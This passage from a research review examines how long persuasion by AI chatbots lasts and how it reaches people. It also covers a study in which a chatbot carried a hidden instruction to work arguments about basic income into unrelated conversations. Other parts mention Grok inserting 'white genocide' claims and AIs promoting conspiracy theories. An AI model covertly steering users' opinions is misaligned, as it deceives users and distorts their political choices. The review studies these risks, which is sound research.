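Some effects mostly fade within a week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. A week later, most of the gain in warmth towards Republicans had gone, and about 0.15 standard deviations remained. Drop-out is unlikely to explain this, since 84 per cent returned and the rate did not differ between the groups.

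Two experiments reported that the effect had not faded two weeks later, and in one of them it seemed to have grown. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot argued for a more lenient view of acts they had rated above 5 and a stricter view of those below 5. Participants also discussed other scenarios with a neutral chatbot.

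Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the effect of the chatbot's arguments for leniency seems to have stayed the same. Their ratings were down by 0.50 points immediately after the conversation and by 0.67 two weeks later, but ratings of the neutral scenarios were also down, by 0.03 and then 0.20. The difference was 0.47 points both times. The standardised effects were larger after two weeks, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the influence had strengthened, but the change in the neutral ratings accounts for the increase in points.

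Regression to the mean is another concern, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale. Ratings started at an average of 5.6 in the neutral scenarios and 7.5 in the others, so the neutral scenarios are a poor guide to how far the higher ratings would have drifted anyway. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean.

The second experiment measured intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) assigned 400 people to either a structured conversation about intellectual humility or an unrelated conversation of similar length. The structured conversation raised humility by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was about the same 14 days later (a retention ratio of 1.02).

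That ratio is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the change between the two effects runs from −0.09 to 0.09 points, and 0.09 is about half the original effect, so true retention could be anywhere from about 50 to 150 per cent. Mahjabin and Baten describe the effect as lasting "without detectable decay", but an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect the loss of a third of the effect.

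*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also reports an experiment that paid people to complete a single task in which the chatbot tried to persuade them. After three weeks, an effect of 0.10 standard deviations remained. This is 28 per cent of the 0.36 standard deviations found immediately after an openly persuasive conversation in the paper's survey experiment, but the percentage doesn't measure how much of an effect lasts, because the two figures come from different people and different tasks.

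The best evidence on political attitudes after one month comes from the first of the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the immediate effect of participants' first conversation with GPT-4o remained, and 42 per cent of the effect of their second. The American election experiment's estimate of 26 per cent is compatible with these figures but too uncertain to add much.

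An earlier experiment found a much more durable effect. In the first of the two main experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a conversation of about eight minutes lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.8 points relative to an unrelated chat. Over the next two months, belief changed by only 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The effect was still 12.7 points when the researchers assumed that the 14 per cent of participants who did not complete the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

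In 2026, Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about this work. It explains that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data that include 748 people in the first experiment, with a summary in which they still report that the effect remained after two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. Errors in the data therefore seem unlikely to explain the main effect,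 but the evidence that it lasted comes only from the first experiment.

### AI and expert humans up to ten months later

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policies, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the policies and were paid to research them. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

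Immediately after the conversation, the AI was consistently more persuasive than humans. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans was higher than the AI's average. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. Differences in the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups.

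In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. Of the 4,055 participants in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months). The table shows the effects among these people, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Immediately | At follow-up (95% interval) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
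| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4) | 27% |

At the follow-up, the AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but most of its effect had faded. The humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, though up to about a quarter of it could have remained. People assigned to the AI and to humans returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead held up when the researchers used reweighting and bounds to account for those who didn't return. The follow-up was not preregistered.

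These results do not show that persuasion by AI lasts longer than persuasion by humans. If both had kept 14 per cent of their effect, the AI's lead would have been 0.8 points, which is within the confidence interval. The follow-up also gave no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, which the researchers had a reason to expect. The AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions that people form with less thought tend not to last.

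About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, which tested donations to Save the Children, participants received another £1 bonus and could again donate any part of it. Neither the conversation with the AI nor the one with a professional canvasser had a detectable effect on the new donation. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

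This result does not show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes. If 14 per cent of the AI's original 14.7 pence lead had survived, that would have been about 2 pence, too small for this follow-up to detect. However, the result makes it unlikely that more than about a third of the lead survived.

### The shape of the decline

The simplest model of fading is a constant rate, in which an effect loses the same share of what is left each month. If R(1) is the retention after one month, retention after t months is

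R(t) = R(1)ᵗ.

On average across the two figures from Hackenburg and colleagues, 39 per cent of the initial effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, 15 per cent would remain after two months, 6 per cent after three and 0.008 per cent after ten. An initial effect of 12.9 points would be about 0.001 points after ten months. The later experiments instead found an effect of 1.9 points, and even the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.4 points.

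The data are not enough to tell whether fading slows down over time or the effects in the later experiments faded more slowly from the start. The one-month figures are for GPT-4o, whereas the later experiments also used newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The later conversations were longer and covered only ten policies, which the debaters had picked as easy to argue for. The participants also differed, as did the news they saw between the two surveys. Fitting a single curve to both sets of results would mean attributing any effects of these differences to the passage of time.

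Two measurements would not be enough to show whether part of the effect is permanent, even if they came from the same people. In all three curves in the table, 39 per cent of the effect remains after one month, and in the last two, 14 per cent remains after ten months. In one of those two, the 14 per cent is permanent and the rest fades quickly at a constant rate. In the other, most of the effect disappears in the first month and the rest slowly fades to nothing.

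| Time since conversation | Constant rate | Part of the effect is permanent | Slow fading after the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 3 months | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 10 months | 0.008% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 years | 0% | 14% | 3% |

If a campaign talks to voters three months before an election, one of the last two curves predicts twice as much remaining influence on election day as the other. Only one of them gives reason to worry about permanent changes in public opinion.

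An average curve can also hide differences between people. If 14 per cent of an effect is permanent, everybody may have kept a seventh of their change, or one person in seven may have kept all of it while the others went back to their old opinions. Researchers could compare retention between groups, such as people who trust AI and people who don't, but they would be comparing two ratios that are each hard to estimate.

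To measure how the effect changes over time, an experiment needs several follow-ups, for instance after a day, a week, a month, three months and ten months. Asking the same people every time could remind them of the conversation and prolong its effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each participant in advance to a single follow-up date.

### Corrected facts and political attitudes

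The experiment on conspiracy theories found no detectable fading after two months, whereas the shift in political attitudes had shrunk by about 60 per cent after one month. One possible explanation is that people can retain a factual correction more easily because they are less likely to hear it disputed. Someone who learns why a photograph that seemed to prove a conspiracy is misleading may never hear a reply to that explanation, but someone whom an AI persuades to support a tax will go on hearing the case against it from politicians, newspapers and friends.

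Facts alone do not make an effect last. The AI in the ten-month study made dozens of factual claims per conversation, and its effect still shrank by 86 per cent. People may remember a fact but stop giving it much weight when they think about the policy, or they may forget it and return to the view that fits their party.

Help with judging facts can wear off quickly too. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested fact-checking help in India, Singapore and the United States, and measured how well people told true claims from false ones. In India, this ability declined 0.38 standard deviations more over the following week among people who had used a chatbot than in the comparison group. In Singapore, the decline was concentrated in claims that participants had already seen. The American results showed no consistent pattern. Groups that received links or static information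 showed no comparable decline. But judging a range of claims is a skill, which may fade differently from a belief about one event.

The results on moral judgements and intellectual humility also do not fit a simple division in which changes in factual beliefs last and changes in attitudes fade. Neither is a factual belief, yet the effects on both showed no detectable fading after two weeks. However, those experiments were too small and too short to be strong evidence against this explanation.

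The comparison between conspiracy theories and politics has other weaknesses. In the conspiracy experiment, participants chose the theory and the AI responded to the evidence they gave for it. In the political experiments, the researchers chose the issues, and many participants may never have thought about them. Opinions on unfamiliar issues could be easier to change and quicker to change back.

A fairer test would measure a fact and an attitude on the same subject. An AI could correct people's estimates of how many asylum seekers arrive each year and, for a random half of them, also argue for a particular asylum policy. A separate group would have a neutral chat. If people who heard both the correction and the argument still gave the right number six months later but had returned to their old view of the policy, the difference in durability would be due to comparing a fact with an attitude,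 because the people, the AI and the interval would be the same.

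## From a paid conversation to ordinary use

Nearly every effect described so far came from conversations that researchers arranged and paid for. Outside a study, nobody has to discuss tax policy with a chatbot, so a company that wanted its chatbot to spread a political view would have to wait for users to raise a related subject or have the chatbot raise it unprompted, which can backfire. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which made the news.

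The effect of AI on a population depends on reach, the share of people who receive the persuasive content in ordinary life, and on how much the content persuades them.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler version of what Grok did, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The service ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. People who already used another chatbot could provide a document describing their preferences, so the new one could adapt to them from the start.

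For the first four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Hidden instruction to persuade | Unrelated subject |
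| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated subject |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive |

The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. American politicians rarely discuss it, so the researchers expected opinions to be fairly easy to change. The policy also relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, which give a chatbot chances to mention it.

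The chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's existing view of basic income. If a conversation touched on taxes, poverty, automation or a similar subject, the chatbot was to mention basic income as one idea in that area and add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. If a second AI model judged that a closing paragraph about basic income was forced, the system deleted it before the participant saw it.

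The researchers paid participants in all three groups $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

### How often the argument came up

The researchers had expected the chatbot to mention basic income at least once to nearly everyone in the stealth group. After five weeks, it had done so for only a third. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest of users in all three groups and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60 per cent of the stealth group. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching this share without the new features would have taken another 11 weeks.

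The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations. The 60 per cent figure is higher because it is a share of people, who averaged 65 conversations each and so had many chances to encounter the argument. If each conversation had independently had a 3.4 per cent chance of including basic income, about 89 per cent of people would have encountered it. The actual share was much lower because the mentions were concentrated among people who often discussed money and work. A subject that comes up in few conversations can therefore still reach many people, but how many depends on whether the same few people keep raising it.

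### A tenth of the effect

The hidden instruction moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued for, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. The openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On the five-point scale, these effects are about 0.05 and 0.49 points.

The researchers also treated one question, about a $1,500 monthly payment, as an imaginary ballot measure. The hidden instruction shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 (16.9 to 24.9).

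Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no build-up. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from zero. A slow build-up is still possible, because each weekly estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02 and most participants had not yet encountered the argument by the fifth week. An effect that rose steadily to 0.034 would have been about 0.017 halfway through, too small for these surveys to detect.

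Differences between subgroups were mostly too uncertain to interpret. The estimated effect was larger among people who had used the service most before the experiment, and among people who had used AI moderately before joining. The difference between trusting and untrusting users, discussed earlier, was also inconclusive.

The group that moves most in a survey experiment may not be the group that moves most in ordinary use, because a chatbot may raise the subject more often with some groups than others. In the open conversations about basic income, supporters moved by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22. With the hidden instruction, opponents moved more, by 0.057 compared with 0.022 for supporters. The chatbot could bring up arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it, so opponents heard its case more often. They had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned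 basic income, compared with 1.8 for supporters. The reversal between the two groups is only suggestive, because the gap between 0.057 and 0.022 could easily be due to chance.

### Why low exposure does not explain the gap

If the covert arguments had little effect only because many people never encountered them, the people who did should have been persuaded about as much as those in the overt group. Comparing these people with everyone else would not be a fair test, because they talk more about money and work and may differ in other ways.

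The complier average causal effect avoids that comparison. Here, a complier is someone who hears the chatbot argue its assigned side if, and only if, they are in the stealth group. Assignment to that group raised the share of people who heard such an argument by 51 percentage points. If assignment had no effect on anyone else, the average effect of 0.034 must come entirely from these 51 per cent:

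complier effect = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07.

The published figure is 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136. The calculation requires two assumptions in addition to random assignment:

- **Exclusion restriction.** Assignment affects opinions only by causing people to hear the argument. This would fail if the hidden instruction also slanted answers about welfare or taxes in conversations that never named basic income.
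- **Monotonicity.** Nobody hears the argument only if they are assigned to the unmodified chatbot. This is plausible, because the unmodified chatbot argued the relevant side to only about 1 per cent of people.

The exclusion restriction is the less certain of the two assumptions. Some people heard the chatbot mention basic income without clearly arguing its assigned side, and the calculation assumes this had no effect on them. If it moved them in the intended direction, 0.07 is too high.

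Low exposure therefore explains only part of the gap. If hearing the covert argument had moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect in the stealth group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Low exposure alone would have reduced the effect from 0.36 to 0.034 only if about 9 per cent of people had heard the argument.

Timing explains some of the rest. The overt group answered immediately after the conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. In the *Science* experiments, about 40 per cent of the effect of a political conversation remained after a month. Applying that figure to the 0.18 gives 0.07, the top of the confidence interval for the stealth effect. Many participants heard the argument less than a month before the survey, so the effect had probably faded less than this.

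The covert argument was also much shorter. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. A covert conversation might contain only a passing remark in an answer about job applications, while an open one contained several minutes of argument, so the two were different treatments.

A hidden instruction may work better when people spend the conversation on the relevant subject. In the single paid task mentioned earlier, which Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks, participants discussed social media with a chatbot. A random half had a chatbot instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the others had one instructed to give a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the later effect on basic income. Nine weeks after the researchers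 removed the instruction, the effect had shrunk to about 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The test was not preregistered and covered a different subject from the later one, but its result makes it less likely that secrecy was the main obstacle to persuasion.

### Whether more exposure produces more persuasion

A dose response is a change in the size of an effect as people receive more of a treatment. If covert persuasion accumulates, people who hear an argument five times should change their views more than those who hear it once. But how often people hear the argument depends partly on the subjects they raise, so comparing them on that basis loses the benefit of random assignment.

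Velez and colleagues predicted each person's dose from conversations held before the experiment. They replayed the first four turns of these conversations with the hidden instruction added, and counted how often the chatbot would have argued about basic income. Participants never saw the new replies. Because the prediction used only earlier conversations, the researchers could calculate it for all three groups and compare people with similar predicted doses.

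In the stealth group, people with more predicted openings did have more persuasive conversations. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. But the effect on opinions did not grow with the number of predicted openings.

This is weaker evidence against a dose response than it may seem. Participants in the stealth group had an average of 1.2 persuasive conversations before the final survey. If the effect of 0.034 standard deviations had been proportional to the number of conversations, each one would have added about 0.03, and the third of participants with the most conversations would have moved only about 0.03 further than the third with the fewest. Given the precision of the average effect, the standard error of a comparison between those two groups would be about 0.044, so the experiment could not reliably detect such a small difference.

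The analysis could detect a large effect. If each additional conversation had added 0.1 standard deviations, the highest third would have moved about 0.11 standard deviations further than the lowest, and the analysis would probably have shown a clear trend. The result is therefore good evidence that a couple of extra remarks do not have a large effect, but we can infer little from it about the effect of dozens.

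Even a clear trend would not have proved that repetition caused it, because people who often talk about work and money may differ from others in ways that affect persuasion. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers would have to randomly assign how many persuasive conversations each person has.

### Repeated conversations without a comparison group

Asking people to return every week solves part of this problem, because everybody then has the same number of conversations. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults in spring 2025. Each person talked to the same AI model about the same subject four times, a week apart. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four models and one of three subjects: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation.

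Each conversation lasted ten turns. The AI had instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and not to let them change the subject. Cards on the screen encouraged the person to challenge the AI. Before each conversation, participants answered questions about their personality and their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how strongly they still held their original view.

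Random assignment lets researchers compare the models. If people who talked to one model consistently reported more change than people who talked to another, the model would be a likely cause of the difference. Researchers can also use the repeated measurements to check whether reported change shrinks after the first week, and whether people who trust AI more report more change later.

The dataset cannot show how much talking to an AI changed anyone's opinions, because every participant talked to one every week. If concern about the climate rose over the month, the cause could equally be a heatwave or the conversations.

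Self-reported change creates a second problem. Someone who reports after every session that their opinion changed a lot may have moved steadily in one direction or gone back and forth and ended where they began. Measuring the opinion itself before the first conversation and after the last would distinguish these cases.

Even the comparison between models has a weakness, because the dataset includes only 29 per cent of the 2,644 people who registered. Carrillo and colleagues kept those who completed all four conversations and every questionnaire, and removed people who gave the same answer to every personality and trust question. The comparison would be biased if one model led more sceptics to drop out than the others did.

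Researchers could better test the effect of repetition by giving everyone four weekly conversations and randomly assigning whether none, one, two or all four are persuasive. Everyone would then spend the same amount of time with the AI and answer the final survey on the same day. The researchers would also need to vary which weeks are persuasive, so that people who have only one persuasive conversation don't always have it a month before the survey.

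### What users noticed

Covert persuasion can lose a company users. In the final survey on basic income, people in the stealth group were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, both by 0.11 standard deviations. These differences were small and only just statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

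The two groups trusted the chatbot about equally and sent similar numbers of messages. However, people were paid for ten conversations a week, so they had a reason to stay even if they disliked the chatbot. Only an experiment in which people could leave without losing money would show how many users a company would lose.

A chatbot that argued more openly would probably drive away more people. The researchers took the opening messages from 437 conversations in which the chatbot had brought up basic income, and generated a new reply to each with instructions to persuade openly. An AI model trained to predict which replies people prefer rated the original, covert replies higher in 67 per cent of pairs. Although this only predicts how users would react, it supports the idea that a company would have to give up some popularity to make its chatbot more persuasive.

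### Combining reach and effect

To estimate the effect on a whole population, researchers can divide people into groups and add up the contributions:

population effect = Σ (share × reach × effect × retention).

For each group, share is its fraction of the population, reach is the fraction of the group that receives the persuasive content, effect is the average immediate effect on those who receive it, and retention is the retention ratio at the time that matters, such as election day.

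Suppose people who follow politics closely often discuss it with a chatbot but are hard to persuade, while everyone else rarely discusses it but is easier to persuade. The table assumes full retention.

| Group | Share | Reach | Effect on people reached | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politically engaged | 20% | 50% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Others | 80% | 5% | 10 points | 0.4 points |
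| Whole population | 100% | 14% | | 0.6 points |

A survey experiment on a representative sample of these people would find an average persuasive effect of 8.4 points. Multiplying this by the average reach of 14 per cent gives about 1.2 points, twice the true figure, because that treats the people a chatbot reaches as typical. Most of them are politically engaged, so the average effect among people reached is only about 4.3 points.

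The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether reach and effect tend to be high in the same people. Here the covariance is negative, so multiplying the averages gives too high an answer. If the easiest people to persuade also used chatbots most, the covariance would be positive and the answer would be too low.

The formula also shows that growth in reach matters more in some groups than in others. The population effect would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 points if every politically engaged person discussed politics with the chatbot, but to 1.8 points if reach among everyone else rose from 5 to 20 per cent.

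The formula requires an effect measured on conversations like the ones people really have. Multiplying reach by the 0.36 from the open conversation would be wrong if most people heard only a passing remark. The formula also leaves out people who hear the argument second-hand, and the possibility that the effects of chatbots arguing for opposite sides partly cancel out.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

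Political conversations are a small share of chatbot use, but the share rises sharply near an election. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, about 0.7 per cent of conversations were about the midterm elections.

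Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, the shares were about 10 per cent for politics and more than 5 per cent for elections or voting. The latter share had risen about tenfold in six weeks. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyses other data from Anthropic, also found that people sought information more than recommendations, and did so more often near elections.

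Surveys of people give a better idea of reach than shares of conversations do. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October, about three weeks before the vote. Eight per cent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. About half of adults use chatbots at all, so this is roughly one chatbot user in six. The survey misses anyone who first asked a chatbot about the election in the final days.

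In another Pew survey, reported in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), 15 per cent of American adults said in August 2026 that they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent in 2025. A further 20 per cent said they rarely did, and 65 per cent said they never did.

These figures measure opportunities for persuasion, not persuasion itself. A chatbot that correctly explains how to register to vote isn't arguing for anyone. Reach in the formula would include only people whose chatbot also argued for one side.

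### The cost of starting a conversation

A political campaign does not own a popular chatbot, so it has to find people willing to talk to one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) include the cost of finding these people when they compare chatbots with advertising. They follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In survey experiments, researchers pay participants to receive the message and measure whether they accept it.

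In two experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive once people had received the message. In the first, a chatbot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for immigrants' access to college funding by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

To estimate the cost of persuading one person, the researchers divided the cost of each contact by the share of people it would persuade. They assumed that a conversation persuades 5 in every 100 people, based on the effect on one of the survey questions after about a month. They then tried three ways of finding participants. One was an advertisement on Meta's platforms that simply invited people to chat, which cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations.

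| Method | Cost per contact | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

Chatbots appear cheaper than the video only because the researchers assumed that, outside the experiment, the video would keep 1 per cent of its effect and the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1 per cent was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median was 14 per cent. If both kept 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot about $340 to $530.

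The right adjustment for chatbots is unknown. Someone who chooses to chat about immigration may pay more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people recruited through Prolific. Compared with advertisements, newer chatbots have done better than the chatbots in these experiments, which would lower the cost.

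Campaigns would also have trouble reaching enough people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain an estimated 5,500 votes.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot does not have to pay for these conversations, so the costs are a poor guide to the risk from an AI company that tries to influence its own users. Such a company has to get its argument into conversations without driving people away, which was also the problem in the basic income experiment.

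### What the experiments imply for elections

There are reasons beyond one small estimate to think that survey experiments overstate the danger. The researchers chose a subject that offered many chances to raise the argument and on which people had weak opinions. They also paid participants for frequent use and added features to encourage economic questions, yet 40 per cent of the stealth group never encountered the argument. More divisive issues would offer fewer chances, and people have firmer opinions on them. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for economic problems.

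*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. A company could try to overcome this by having its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but outsiders could detect the change by regularly sending the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. Steering users on many issues at once would give outsiders even more evidence.

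The counterargument is that the experiment tested a deliberately weak form of persuasion. The hidden instruction allowed only one or two remarks per conversation, and nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade. Participants had used the service for only four weeks before the experiment began, and the researchers had told them they might encounter persuasive information. A determined company could train its model to persuade, favour certain sources in its search results, and influence people who have relied on its chatbot for years.

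Such a company might not need to hide its arguments in conversations about other subjects, because users increasingly raise elections themselves. This is a particular concern in judicial races and ballot measures, where people often know little about the choices. Some ask the chatbot to help them decide just before they vote, which leaves little time for the effect to fade.

Small shifts can also decide close elections. Suppose 8 per cent of voters ask a chatbot about a ballot measure shortly before voting, and a quarter of them use one that favours the Yes side. If its answers moved votes by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation about basic income did, the Yes share would rise by 0.08 × 0.25 × 21, or about 0.4 points. Each switched vote is lost by one side and gained by the other, so the margin would change by about 0.8 points. That would reverse a result of 50.3 to 49.7 but not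 one of 51 to 49.

The 21-point figure is the least certain number in this calculation. It comes from a conversation designed to change people's minds, followed immediately by a survey question whose answer had no consequences. A slanted answer to a voter's own question could have a much smaller effect, and none of these studies measured that effect.

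## Long-term change that agreement and satisfaction do not show

Researchers studying an election can ask how much of an effect remains on election day. Everyday use of a chatbot for news, advice and company has no equivalent date, so companies and researchers often rely on what they can record immediately: whether people agree with the chatbot, follow its suggestions, rate it highly and come back.

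For many purposes, agreement and satisfaction are measured too early. Someone who rates advice about a quarrel straight after talking to a chatbot doesn't yet know how the other person will react, and someone who gets the right answer with a chatbot's help may not be able to get it alone. Ratings collected over months are also skewed because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate it 8 out of 10 and the other half rate it 4. If half of the second group stop using it, the average rating rises from 6 to 6.7, although nobody's opinion has improved.

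### Ratings and accuracy

People sometimes rate an AI that misleads them more highly than a more accurate one. In the first of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI that promoted a theory 6.15 out of 10 for giving them new information, and the AI that debunked one 5.14. They also found the promoting AI more collaborative and its arguments stronger, and thought the two AIs about equally unbiased. Of the checkable claims each AI made for its side, 26.5 per cent of the promoting AI's were false, compared with 11.8 per cent of the debunking AI's. The researchers suggest that people liked the promoting AI because it confirmed something they already half believed.

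When the researchers pooled all the conversations from the four experiments in which the AI had complied, they found the opposite. The debunking AI scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than the promoting AI on a combination of the same ratings (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.30). The second experiment had repeated the pattern of the first, so the reversal must come from the last two, which used a prompt requiring accurate arguments and a set of newer models. Refusals could also explain part of it, because most of GPT-5.2's promoting conversations dropped out of the comparison while its debunking ones could stay in.

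Someone choosing between the two AIs by participants' ratings would have picked the misleading one in the first experiment but the more accurate one in the pooled data. The gap in ratings there did not clearly depend on how false the AI's claims were (p = 0.12), which suggests that participants were not rating accuracy.

### Better answers without better judgement

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from an AI teaches people to judge news without it. The study followed 67 British and American adults for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which argued for the correct answer, and finally judged new items alone.

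Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than before the discussion. But between the first session and the last, accuracy on the new items measured straight after the discussion fell by 15.3 points. Nearly all of this decline was on fabricated items.

The judgements at the start of each session measure lasting skill better, because participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. The accuracy of these judgements fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. The two declines differ by 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 6 if their errors are independent. The study therefore does not clearly show that using the chatbot made people less accurate immediately afterwards than they were at the start of a session.

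The study also had no group that did the same task without AI. Scores may have declined because participants grew bored or because the items in later sessions were harder, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would help to explain the decline. The large improvement with the chatbot did not lead to a visible improvement without it, although boredom could have hidden a small gain.

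The researchers also classified participants by how their written comments changed over the four weeks. They judged that 27 per cent had begun as sceptics and come to feel that the AI was teaching them, 21 per cent had become dependent on it, and 12 per cent had grown more sceptical. The rest had stayed either collaborative or self-reliant. These groups are hard to tell apart, because the same participant's comments, including "I was fairly passive in this process", are used to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence. The researchers do not report accuracy separately for each group, so it is unclear whether those who felt they were learning had learned anything.

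The kind of help a chatbot gives may affect how much people learn. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be less accurate on fabricated items during the discussion (a correlation of −0.18) but more accurate alone afterwards (0.29, p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers examined about 20 conversational strategies and did not assign them at random. If the pattern is real, a company that chose the chatbot whose users were most accurate while using it would choose one that teaches them less.

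### Advice that people follow

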